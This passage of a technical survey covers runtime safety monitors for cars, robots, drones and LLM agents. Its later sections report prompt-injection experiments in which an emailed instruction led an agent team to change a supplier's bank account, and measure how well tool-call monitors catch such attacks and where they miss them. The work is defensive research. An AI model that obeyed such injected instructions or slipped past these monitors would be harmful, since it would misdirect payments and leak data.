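All of these monitors rely on their measurements being correct, and the study assumes that some other mechanism protects the sensor data. But in a car, even the distance to the vehicle ahead is calculated by perception software, which often contains large neural networks. If that software misses a pedestrian, a monitor that uses its output will check the safety conditions as if the pedestrian were not there.

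The monitor could instead have its own, simpler perception. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, considered this and concluded that it would not work for self-driving cars. They want a monitor to have three properties:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the controller's proposed action is dangerous.
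- **Sensitive:** it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions, which means preventing avoidable collisions and not just softening them.

A monitor that never lets the car move is sensitive, and one that never intervenes is tolerant. Both are trivial to verify. A monitor that is both sensitive and tolerant has to distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones, and software that can do this is usually too complex to verify.

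Their example is snow. A LiDAR scanner measures distances with laser pulses, and in a snowfall some pulses bounce off flakes close to the car. If the monitor treats every close reflection as an obstacle, it brakes on an empty road. If it reacts only when at least 10% of the points are close, it overlooks a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. An algorithm that separates snowflakes from motorcycles would solve both problems, but then somebody has to verify that algorithm. (The paper also mentions a threshold of 90% and says that snow would set it off. This looks like a slip, because a higher threshold makes the monitor intervene less.)

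Current automatic emergency braking systems are fairly simple, but they may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system.

This argument rests on engineering experience, not a proof. Jackson and colleagues write only that tolerance and sensitivity together seem to require complex perception. The argument is most convincing for cameras, where even a simplified monitor would probably need a neural network, and less convincing for slow machines in controlled places. The warehouse robot could stop for every close reflection with little disruption, because there is no falling snow indoors to trigger needless stops.

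### Evidence from the controller

Certified control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The untrusted main controller does the perception and assembles a certificate, which contains the proposed action and selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The monitor only checks this certificate. The sensor signs each reading, so the controller can select readings but can't forge them.

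In the snow example, the controller removes the points that it takes for snowflakes and submits the rest. The monitor then checks three things:

1. Every submitted point is at least the stopping distance away.
2. The points extend across the whole lane, from side to side and from top to bottom.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set maximum.

The safety argument is geometric. If neighbouring points in a row are at most δ apart and the outermost points lie within δ of the lane's edges, any stretch of the lane wider than δ contains at least one point. An obstacle wider than δ and tall enough to cross a row must therefore have a point on it. If the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, so is that point, and the certificate fails the first check. If the controller omits the point, the gap is too wide and the certificate fails the third check.

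Snowflakes are small and scattered, so removing them leaves no large gaps unless the snowfall is very heavy. The monitor only has to check that whatever the controller removed was too small to matter, without identifying it as snow.

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its specification, and used an automated solver to check the geometric statement for rows of fewer than 100 points. The solver checked only one dimension, however, and the paper's limit for the vertical dimension is slightly too small. The paper calculates the height of the tallest obstacle that can escape detection by adding the maximum deviation of a point from its row to the maximum distance between rows. But the deviation should be added twice, because points in the upper row can deviate upwards while those in the lower row deviate downwards. With rows 10 cm apart and deviations of 2 cm,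 the gap could be 14 cm, so a 13 cm obstacle could fit through it even though the stated limit is 12 cm. The error is easy to correct and doesn't affect the method.

The experiments used a one-tenth-scale model car with a LiDAR scanner. Confetti falling in front of the car simulated snow, and the monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. The researchers then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin plastic cables representing fallen branches. The monitor rejected the certificate because of the gap this left. The researchers report no number of runs, detection rate or warning time, so the experiments show that the design can work but not how often it does.

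The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller's part had 2,162, of which 2,064 belong to two general-purpose libraries and 98 to the snow filter and certificate. The ratio of almost 70 to 1 is a fair measure of what somebody would otherwise have to verify, but it partly reflects the choice of libraries. The test car's sensor readings were not yet signed. In a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 points with a simple shared secret took 1.4 milliseconds.

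The certificate can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, very thin object. It also describes a single moment, so a person walking towards the car can make a clear stopping distance insufficient, as happened in the third case for condition B. The main drawback is that if a bug prevents the controller from producing a good certificate, the monitor stops the car even on an empty road. The monitor is therefore proven to reject the kinds of unsafe action it covers, but whether it allows safe actions depends on unverified software.

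### Comparing two sensors

Comparing independent sensors takes fewer resources. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026) describes a flight test of a six-rotor drone with a neural network that detects people near the landing site. Mannequins stood in for the people. For each person the network detected in the camera image, a monitor checked whether the LiDAR image had shown an object at the same place within the last 200 milliseconds. In the examples shown, the monitor confirmed two correct detections and rejected a false one.

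Such a check reduces false detections, but it can't find a person whom the network has missed. It may even do harm by discarding correct detections of people. The areas covered by the camera and the LiDAR scanner overlap only partly, so a real person outside the overlap has no matching object. The formula that converts LiDAR positions into camera positions is also valid only within a certain altitude range. For a drone about to land, discarding the detection of a real person is a worse error than avoiding a mannequin that isn't there.

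### Rules over a learned representation

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) puts a neural network inside the monitor, which is nearly the opposite of the approach in certified control. The network, a pretrained encoder, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes should have embeddings that are close together, so an engineer can define "the gripper is not holding the object" with a few reference images. The statement counts as true while the embedding of the current image is within a distance ε of the nearest reference embedding.

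Temporal operators then work as usual. In one example, the rule is that the gripper must never hold the object, with ε set to 0.409 and no separately trained detector for "holding". The distances in four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeds ε, so the monitor reports a violation there, when the gripper has closed.

The choice of ε determines which errors the monitor makes. One method picks the value with the best F1 score on labelled examples. Another, conformal calibration, is designed to miss few events. It sorts n calibration scores and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 demonstrations and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest. The guarantee on the error rate holds only if new runs statistically resemble the calibration runs, which is doubtful in the unusual situations where a monitor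 is most needed.

The first test used 100 trajectories of a simulated vehicle, whose true position was available for comparison. F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85 for single events and simple combinations of them. For the event of reaching a goal, conformal calibration raised the share of correctly detected time steps from 83% to 93%, while the share of correct reports fell from 87% to 79%. In three simulated tasks with robot arms, the average F1 score was 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two existing methods. Scores ranged from 0.593 for sorting blocks to 0.961 for picking up and placing an object.

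On five recordings of real robots, the monitor reached an average F1 score of 0.813 and got the order of the task's phases right in four. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, scored 0.390, but it dates from 2024 and has only two billion parameters, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do. Kapoor and colleagues measured the monitor's agreement with the true state of the task but not its warning time, so it is unclear how early it would report a developing danger.

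The temporal part of the monitor can be exactly right about the distances, but no proof connects them to the physical situation, such as a distance of 0.4 to an open gripper. In the terms of Jackson and colleagues, the encoder becomes part of the software that has to be trusted. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't yet fully interpret these conditions and that the monitor works poorly when the encoder places different situations close together, as happened in the recording whose phases the monitor put in the wrong order. The method is useful where the alternative is no monitor at all, as with many tasks that have no measurable stand-in such as speed, but it's a weak basis for a final safeguard.

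### A proved model and a real controller

A real controller may also not behave like the model in a proof. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines this problem in Autoware, an open-source driving system in real-world use. The component it studies turns a planned route into steering and acceleration commands. Ishii used the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove two properties of a simplified model. First, the vehicle stays within a margin ε of the arc to its next waypoint and arrives there at nearly the intended speed. Second, if the waypoint is ahead and the vehicle is moving, some sequence of commands takes it there from any state the model allows.

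Ishii then checked recorded simulator runs against the conditions of the proof, much as ModelPlex monitors do. The runs covered 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each performed on a simple simulator and on a more detailed one with a physics engine. A script cut the logs into overlapping windows, each ending at a waypoint, producing more than 2,600 for the simple simulator and about 2,000 for the detailed one. These are the results for a margin of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

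| Result for the window | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions met, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conditions broken on the way, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken on the way, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |

Every window that met all the conditions reached its waypoint, at this and every other setting. This result goes beyond the proof, which shows only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware issues them. The proof covers only the windows in the first two rows, so it gives no assurance for about 16% of windows in one simulator and 23% in the other. With a position margin of 5 cm, the share of windows that met the conditions and reached the waypoint fell to 63.9% and 43.7%.

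Seven tasks on the simple simulator and 19 on the detailed one produced no logs because planning or control failed. Ishii excluded these tasks from the analysis and could not determine the exact cause of the failures on the detailed simulator, though the failed tasks tended to involve sharper curves. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of model fit, but a safety engineer would most want to understand the failed runs. The study injected no faults and ran the monitor only on stored logs, so it reports no warning times. Ishii considers the check computationally light enough to run online.

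### Blocking robot commands

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) tests a monitor that intervenes during the run in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. In ROS 2, a long task such as driving to a shelf is an "action". A program sends a goal, and the part of the robot responsible accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. A monitor has to send a proper rejection for a forbidden goal, because if it only deleted the goal, the sender would wait indefinitely. If the robot has already accepted the goal, the monitor has to cancel it.

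The test robot was a simulated vehicle with an arm and a gripper. Separate programs control its driving and its arm, and neither has full information about the other. The monitor enforced three rules that resemble condition A:

- Driving may start only with the arm folded or in a compact carrying position.
- The arm accepts no new movement while the robot is driving.
- The gripper accepts no command to open while the robot is driving.

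In one scenario, a command to move the arm arrived during a five-metre drive. In the other, a command to open the gripper arrived after the robot had carried a box for two metres. Without the monitor, the arm moved in the first scenario and the box fell in the second. With the monitor, the robot rejected both commands and kept driving. The scenarios tested two rules with one staged conflict each, and neither included an attempt to start driving with the arm extended.

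The rules as written also leave a gap. Suppose the arm accepts a command to extend, and a driving goal arrives a moment later, while the joints are still close to the folded position. The driving goal passes its check, and since the arm's command came first, no rule stops the arm, so the robot drives while its arm extends. Condition A avoids this gap because it restricts the configuration itself rather than the requests that lead to it.

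To measure the overhead, Paltrinieri and Ferrando timed very short actions that compute a sequence of numbers, in 7,600 combinations of workload and set-up. The monitor approved everything, so the results reflect only the time spent intercepting and forwarding messages. The median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it. With a single sender and receiver, the monitor added 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. That is negligible for a ten-second drive, but a long drive also sends more progress messages, and the monitor stops to check each one. The tests ran one action at a time, so they don't show how long actions would wait for each other when several run at once.

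### Detection without recovery

A car can drive safely and still fail at its task, for instance by missing a required checkpoint or running out of fuel. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) inject faults that can cause such failures into the high-level commands of a simulated car. Before each command, their monitor predicts several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer finish its mission, and a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

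The tests used the same 108 runs with faults for each method. The car completed its mission in 44% of them without a monitor and in 73% with the predictive monitor, which also reduced the share of runs in which the car entered a forbidden area from 31% to 15%. The predictive monitor detected 59% of the mission faults and took 0.08 milliseconds per step. Monitors that check only driving safety inevitably detected none of the mission faults because they have no information about the mission.

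A monitor that checked the mission's current state without predicting detected 41% of the faults, but the success rate stayed at 44%. By the time the monitor reacted, the mission could often no longer be saved. Predicting one step ahead raised the success rate to 52% and four steps raised it to 72%, but eight steps raised it only to 73%.

In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, with no clear trend as the prediction grew longer. These false-alarm rates are rough, because the success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth and there may have been as few as six runs per setting.

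In all 30 of the predictive monitor's failed runs, the fallback controller took over but could not save the mission. In 24 of them, the car also violated a driving-safety limit, and in nine the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness is recovery. A better detector would help in some of these runs, but most need a fallback controller that can plan a new route through dense traffic.

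Schirmer found the same weakness in simulations of cargo aircraft that had to stay inside a permitted area. When an aircraft crossed the boundary, the monitor ended the flight. Two designs came down by parachute and stayed within their 400 m safety buffer in every wind condition. The third, a gyrocopter, cuts its engine and spirals down on its freely turning rotor. Its buffer was 1,200 m, but some flights drifted beyond it in a strong tailwind of 12.4 m/s. The monitor met its specification in those flights too, but the buffer was too small for the wind. Schirmer proposes enlarging the buffer or not flying in such conditions.

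### How often the faults occur

The detection rates in these studies are averages over faults that the researchers chose. Tsai and Hariri triggered faults near checkpoints, forbidden areas and points where fuel was tight, because faults matter most there. Zhou and colleagues matched their fault types to recalls of medical devices, which is evidence that such faults happen but not of how often per hour of use. In their tests, the share of faults that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across patients. A different mix of faults or patients would have given a different average.

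The frequency of faults also determines what an alarm means. Take the learned rules for the car, which missed 5% of hazards and raised a false alarm in 4% of the hazard-free parts of runs. The table applies these rates to 10,000 half-minute drives, first with as many hazards as in the experiment and then with one. (The original rates refer to parts of a run, so this is an approximation.)

| | Hazards as in the experiment | One hazard |
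|---|---|---|
| Hazardous drives | 3,990 | 1 |
| Correct alarms | about 3,790 | about 1 |
| False alarms | about 240 | about 400 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 94% | 0.2% |

The monitor is the same in both columns, but in the second it would give the driver about five false alarms per hour, and the driver would probably switch it off. The false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about 400 before half of the alarms were correct. That factor could be too high, because ordinary driving may set off fewer false alarms than runs with injected faults.

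## Systems whose configuration changes while they run

When a warehouse robot speeds up, its monitor reads a new value for a variable it already tracks. When a sixth robot joins a fleet of five, the monitor must also track that robot's speed, arm and battery, and a rule that robots must stay at least 1 m apart covers 15 pairs instead of 10. A monitor that checks only the original 10 pairs would report no violation even if the new robot drove into another one.

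Rushby pointed out in 2008 that late changes complicate certification. Certifiers traditionally examine a system in its final form, but its configuration often becomes final only when developers integrate the parts, when the software loads or while the system runs, which may be after certifiers have gathered their evidence. If somebody then replaces a component, a proof about the old system cannot be assumed to hold for the new one until somebody rechecks it.

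The fuel failure on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how such a configuration can go wrong. Both fuel computers had known faults but still met the minimum requirements for flight. The system put the computer it rated healthier in charge, but that computer could not send commands.

### Rules about vehicles on a map

A rule that must still apply as vehicles arrive and leave can't name particular vehicles. It has to apply to every vehicle and describe how things are arranged. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) develops a three-layer family of languages for writing such rules, called configuration logics.

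The first layer describes the map as a graph whose vertices are positions and whose edges are stretches of road, each with a length and, if needed, a shape. The formula x → y is true of a map that consists of exactly one stretch of road, from x to y. The arrow stands for a road, not for "implies". The operator + joins maps, so (x → y) + (y → z) describes two stretches in a row. The formula (x → y) + true is true of any map that contains the stretch from x to y. A rule can therefore refer to one junction without describing the rest of the road network.

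The second layer adds vehicles, each with a position, speed, lane and planned route. The third adds the temporal operators "next" and "until". One of the traffic rules that Bozga and Sifakis formalise tells drivers to yield to traffic already in a roundabout. In simplified form, it says that for every car c,

always (c is at the entrance ⇒ (c is at the entrance U no car in the roundabout is within d of c)).

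Here ⇒ means "implies", and d is measured along the other car's planned route. The rule applies only where the map contains a roundabout. The rule works as follows when d is 20 m (an illustrative figure).

| Time (s) | Nearest car heading for c | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | first car, 12 m away | c stays at the entrance |
| 2 | second car, 15 m away | c stays at the entrance |
| 5 | none within 20 m | c may enter |

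Car c breaks the rule if it drives in at 3 s, when the second car is 8 m away. The formula names neither the first car nor the second, so it works for whichever cars are there. A car that will leave the roundabout before it reaches c does not count, so the monitor needs the other drivers' routes. A simulator has this information. A monitor on board a real car would have to predict the routes from the indicators, or count every approaching car and make its own car wait longer than the rule requires.

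Bozga and Sifakis propose checking such rules during a run by separating time from configuration. At each moment, a constraint solver evaluates each part about the map and the vehicles as true or false. An ordinary finite-state monitor then handles "always" and "until". They only sketch this method and report no tests of it. Their runs also keep the map and the set of vehicles fixed, so handling a road closure during a run would require an extension.

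### Paths of any length

Some safety conditions limit which parts of a system can be reached from others. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (October 2026), Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues studied a simulated AI agent that plans medical evacuations and handles casualty records. The agent can open channels between computer networks while it works. Under the containment rule, a casualty record must never be in a forbidden network, and no chain of open channels may lead from the record's location to one.

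Let E(x, y) mean that a channel is open from x to y. A chain of one step is E(x, y), and a chain of two steps is

there is a z such that E(x, z) and E(z, y).

A chain of three channels needs another intermediate point in the formula, and each further channel adds one more. Kekatos and colleagues show that no single formula of metric first-order temporal logic, the language of MonPoly and VeriMon, expresses containment for networks of every size. Their proof uses the known result that first-order logic can't define reachability over graphs of unlimited size. The temporal operators don't help, because they connect different moments, while the whole chain of channels exists at one moment.

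The result applies only when the size of the network has no fixed limit. In a network of at most n computers, a chain without loops has at most n − 1 steps, so a long enough formula works until the network has more than n computers. An engineer could also list every path in the current network, but the list would be out of date as soon as the agent opened a channel. Temporal logics with recursion can express containment directly.

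It is also a limit on the language, not on monitors. An ordinary graph search can determine whether a forbidden network is reachable, and the monitor of Kekatos and colleagues runs one. In their example, the agent opens a channel to a partner organisation's network, and the monitor detects the violation at that step, before the record moves.

### Drones with bad settings

ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source flight-control programs with hundreds of settings, many of which an operator can change by radio during flight. Researchers look for dangerous settings by fuzzing, which means running the program, usually in a simulator, on many automatically generated inputs and watching for unsafe behavior.

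*RVFUZZER*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, varies the settings of both programs, along with the wind and the flight path. Its detector measures the gap between the controller's target state and the state the sensors report, averages it over a short period and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. The tool found 89 faults in how the programs restrict their settings, 87 of them new. In some cases the program did not check the allowed range properly, and in others the range itself included dangerous values.

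*PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) added commands to the inputs and tested the programs against 56 rules written in metric temporal logic. Its fuzzer computes a margin for each rule, much as monitors for signal temporal logic do, and prioritises inputs that shrink it. One rule says that ArduPilot's parachute may open only if the motors are armed and the drone is in neither of two acrobatic modes, is not climbing, and is above a minimum altitude. In the paper's example, the minimum was 100 m. The fuzzer requested the parachute at 95 m, and ArduPilot rejected the request. The fuzzer then increased the throttle and requested the parachute again at 104 m. It opened at 106 m while the drone was still climbing, because ArduPilot had checked the altitude but not whether the drone was climbing.

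In 48 hours, the fuzzer found 156 new bugs in ArduPilot, PX4 and a third program, Paparazzi. The developers acknowledged 106 of them.

| Inputs needed to trigger the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Settings alone | 120 |
| Commands alone | 10 |
| Environment alone | 2 |
| Settings and commands | 20 |
| Settings and environment | 3 |
| All three | 1 |

A tester who varies only one kind of input would miss the 24 bugs in the last three rows. Still, settings alone account for more than three quarters of the bugs. In 84 of these 156 cases, the program simply did not check whether a value was within its range.

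Settings that are each within range can be dangerous together, so range checks on single settings are not enough. Han, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, searched for such combinations in ArduPilot. They trained a predictor on logs of simulated flights so that they did not have to fly every candidate. The search examined 46,500 configurations and labelled 2,319 as bad, and further checks confirmed 2,036 of those. They also tried 106 of the bad configurations on real drones, which strayed off course or crashed. These numbers do not show how common bad configurations are in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find them.

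Han and colleagues also found 564 cases in which ArduPilot blocked take-off with a bad configuration but accepted the same configuration in flight. This is the most useful finding here for designing monitors, because ArduPilot already had a check that detected these bad configurations but ran it only before take-off.

Later tools have found more. *ConTest*, which uses control theory to guide the search, found 253 faults of the *RVFUZZER* type in ArduPilot and PX4, 58 of them new. According to a conference summary of a talk by Wang (2026), *ADGFUZZ* found 87 bugs in ArduPilot and 35 in PX4. The studies define bugs differently, so their totals are not comparable, and the totals don't show how often operators choose such settings. *RouthSearch* (2025), however, describes abnormal flight as a frequent result of misconfiguration and notes that users without much expertise may struggle with the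 automatic tuning tools.

### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent that reads email can come across hidden instructions from an attacker, an attack known as prompt injection. Meta's Rule of Two is a rule of thumb for limiting the damage. An agent should have at most two of the following properties:

- It reads untrusted input.
- It can reach private data.
- It can change something or send something out of the system.

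In November 2026, Alhindi's *Taming AI Agents with seL4* applied the rule to a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Each agent follows the rule on its own.

| Agent | Its own properties | How text from an email reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | untrusted input | directly |
| Invoice | private data, can make changes | from the email agent |
| Coordinator | private data, can make changes | from the invoice agent |
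| Approval | private data, can make changes | through a shared ledger |
| Payment | private data, can make changes | through a shared ledger |

The team breaks the rule because four agents that see private data and can make changes may also receive text that an outsider wrote. Alhindi's check finds this with a graph search that computes the set of agents untrusted text can reach and the set private data can reach. The team fails if any agent in both sets can change something. Like containment, the rule depends on paths of any length.

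The answer is only as good as the graph. Each agent and tool runs in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked security proofs, and the check reads the graph from the same specification that the kernel enforces. An agent therefore can't use a link that is missing from the graph. (The prototype itself runs on an emulated platform that the seL4 proofs don't cover.)

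Alhindi then ran the team 40 times with an email containing an instruction for any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in 7 the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker, because the team had already approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment would have used the new ones. In a second version of the team, a simple parser replaced the email agent and passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The instruction reached no agent in 40 runs.

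The rates come from one attack email and one old language model, GPT-4o mini, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The graph result doesn't depend on the model, but it assumes that the parser's four fields are harmless, which is reasonable only if a sender can't fit an instruction into the supplier's name. Some teams, such as one that has to summarise customers' messages, can't use a parser at all.

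The graph also shows only which functions an agent can call, not whether a particular call is right. In a separate benchmark test, Alhindi gave an agent access to only the functions its task needed, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. All the attacks that still succeeded used functions the task needed, and about half paid the attacker through the function for paying bills.

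### Checking tools in two phases

A single agent can have the same problem if it uses several tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. The paper's own design, from July 2026, checks the tools in two phases.

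The first phase runs before the session starts. Every tool has a policy that specifies the most sensitive data it handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether it sends data outside the organisation, and which network zones it may run in. The checker merges the policies of all requested tools and keeps the strictest value of each item. It rejects the set if, for example, one tool handles confidential data and another sends data out. The merged policy can only become stricter as tools are added, so a reviewer who has approved a set needs to examine only what a new tool changes.

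Checking tools only in pairs would miss some conflicts. Suppose one tool may run in zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone is allowed for all three, so the set fails.

The second phase tracks the data that the agent actually touches. If S is the session's sensitivity so far and r is the sensitivity of the next file, the update is

S becomes max(S, r).

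S never goes down during a session. A ban on sending data out is never lifted during a session either, so once the agent has read a file with such a ban, its next attempt to use an outbound tool ends the session. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents, queries confidential salary data and then tries to upload something to the cloud, but the monitor blocks the upload.

Under the rules as written, though, the first phase would have blocked that session from starting, because the database tool handles confidential data and the upload tool sends data out. The second phase matters more when a file is more sensitive than its tool's policy covers, such as when a web tool rated for public data opens a confidential page.

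The first phase is also very strict. With 16 sample policies, its default mode blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples, and a looser mode blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures do not measure how many dangerous combinations the checker catches. Of the 95 pairs that the default mode blocked, 91 failed simply because the two policies had different sensitivity levels. The policy for sending email was incompatible with all the others, so an agent could not look something up in the internal wiki and email the answer to a colleague.

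### What to check before the run

These cases suggest a division of labour between checks on the configuration and monitors that watch behaviour.

| Violation | What decides it | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Setting outside its range | the value | before the run and at every change |
| Dangerous combination of allowed settings | how the drone flies with them | in simulation, before anyone uses them |
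| Outsider's text can reach an agent that makes payments | links and permissions | before the run and at every change |
| Parachute opens during a climb | the drone's motion | during the run |
| Payment to the wrong account | the recipient | during the run |
| Confidential file leaves the organisation | which file the agent opened | during the run |

The first three violations are present in the configuration before anything goes wrong. In the *PGFUZZ* study, 125 of the 156 bugs involved a missing range check or a range that was too wide. A monitor in flight would detect such a fault only once the drone became unstable, and a fallback controller that used the same settings would not help. A check before the run also covers routes that no attack has used yet. In 17 of Alhindi's 40 runs, the malicious instruction never reached the coordinator, so a monitor on the coordinator would have detected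 nothing in those runs.

The early check has to cover the case where the agents use every link and tool they have, so it rejects many configurations that would have caused no harm. Delaying the decision until the agent opens a particular file avoids some of these rejections, but the agent may then have to stop halfway through a task.

### When the configuration changes

A check made before a run applies only to the configuration that was checked. Alhindi's analysis requires a team whose members and links never change, so it would have to be repeated whenever an agent created another agent. The 564 ArduPilot cases illustrate the consequences of not repeating the check.

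The safest approach is to treat the reconfiguration itself as an action that needs approval. Kekatos and colleagues apply each proposed action to a copy of the monitor's world model, check the result and carry out the action only if the check passes. This works for changes to settings, permissions and channels, but not for the warehouse robot's tool changes, which the monitor can't prevent. The check must also cover every way of making a change. In one of their experiments, three tools could place records in restricted locations without being checked against the containment rule.

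When a system's configuration changes, the monitor has to select the conditions that apply to the new one. Kekatos and colleagues do this with guards, statements that must be true before a rule takes effect. One of their rules forbids an aircraft with a protective medical marking from carrying ammunition across the front line. The guard is that the aircraft is beyond the line, and until then the rule counts as satisfied.

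They prove that adding a guard can never cause an extra refusal. But a wrong guard can switch a rule off without anyone noticing. In their design, a statement about an object with no known location counts as false. If the aircraft's position were missing from the monitor's data, for example, the guard would be false and the ammunition rule would not apply.

A monitor needs the right rule and the history that the rule depends on. The aircraft receives its marking and cargo before it reaches the line, so a monitor that began recording only at the line would have no record of either. A guard should therefore switch off only the verdict and leave the recording on.

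The warehouse robot has the same problem with condition B. Suppose its sensors detect a person at 4.0 s, which sets a deadline at 5.5 s. At 4.5 s the robot drives onto a ramp, and the monitor loads the ramp version of the rule. If this version starts with an empty timer, the deadline is lost, and the robot can continue at full speed without the monitor reporting a violation. The monitor should keep the old deadline unless the ramp rule sets an earlier one.

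For condition C, the monitor has to keep each robot's inspection bit after the robot leaves the fleet. Otherwise a robot with an uninspected tool could rejoin with a clean record. A new robot's bit should start as false, as after a restart.

Agents need the equivalent for data. In the two-phase design, a session starts at the "public" level unless someone specifies the input's sensitivity. If an agent with confidential data gives a summary to a new session, and nobody passes on the sensitivity level or labels the summary, the new session can send the summary anywhere.

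## Monitoring AI agents that use tools

Checks on links and permissions, such as the Rule of Two, limit what an AI agent could do. A monitor needs the agent's trace to judge how the agent uses its access. For a language-model agent, the trace consists mainly of tool calls (requests to read a file, send an email or pay a bill) and their results.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, define the configuration of such an agent as five items: the system with the current state of its tools, the text that the model will read next, the model's latest output, the tool call waiting to run, and the latest tool result. The agent then repeats four steps:

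1. The model reads its input and produces an output.
2. The surrounding software finds a tool call in that output.
3. The tool runs.
4. The software adds the result to the model's input.

Only step 3 changes anything outside the conversation, such as a bank balance, so a monitor can hold the call at any point before it. Step 4 brings in new stimuli. An email or web page that a tool returns goes into the same input as the user's request, which is how a prompt injection reaches the model. The monitor only has to check whether the next call is allowed, not whether the text has misled the model.

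### Single calls and histories

A monitor can check some rules using only the pending tool call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can transfer money. Before each transfer, the monitor checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm.

Other violations don't show up in any single call. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, construct four traces that break a rule even though every call in them also occurs in a permitted trace:

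- The agent issues a refund before it has checked the refund policy.
- The agent edits a file after a money-laundering check that should have frozen it.
- The agent makes a third transfer when the limit is two.
- The agent reads untrusted text and then sends a message without asking for confirmation again.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same command can be harmless at first and harmful later. Its monitor keeps a sensitivity label for every file and passes the label on when the agent copies data.

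| Step | Command | Report's label beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload the report | public | allowed |
| 2 | copy the confidential inventory into the report | public | allowed |
| 3 | upload the report | sensitive | blocked |

The rule "no deletion without prior approval of that object" also depends on history. In first-order temporal logic, it reads

for every o, always (delete(o) → once approved(o)),

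where "once" means "now or at some earlier moment". Approval for file 1 does not cover file 2, just as the inspection of one robot in a fleet does not clear another.

The approval in this formula never expires, so the agent could delete file 1, restore it and delete it again a month later. A time window prevents that. For example, if consent to an export lasts 24 hours, an export 12 hours after the consent is allowed and one after 48 hours is a violation.

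### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well such conditions detect attacks. All the agent runs they used came from other researchers' published work. They translated the tool calls in those runs into events and checked them with MonPoly, the monitor for metric first-order formulas.

Most of the runs came from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the text that its tools return. Each run has a label showing whether the attack succeeded. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which the calls look harmless individually but the chain ends in a harmful step.

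Five generic conditions each require an earlier approval for one type of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- committing money
- sending data out
- operating or reconfiguring a device

These conditions are weaker than the deletion rule above because they ignore the object. Any approval earlier in the run satisfies them.

At least one condition fired on the final, harmful call in 71.8% of the STAC chains (347 of 483). The AgentDojo results varied a lot between its four task sets.

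| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack messaging | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |

Alarms on banking runs are almost no use, even though the banking row has the best detection result. If one banking run in a hundred contained a successful attack, an alarm would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to only 1.2%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the generic conditions suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking calls.

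The table covers runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the frequency of successful attacks is weak evidence about current agents. The monitor's results also depend on the actions a model tends to take. Across the 22 models in AgentDojo's recordings, the conditions flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

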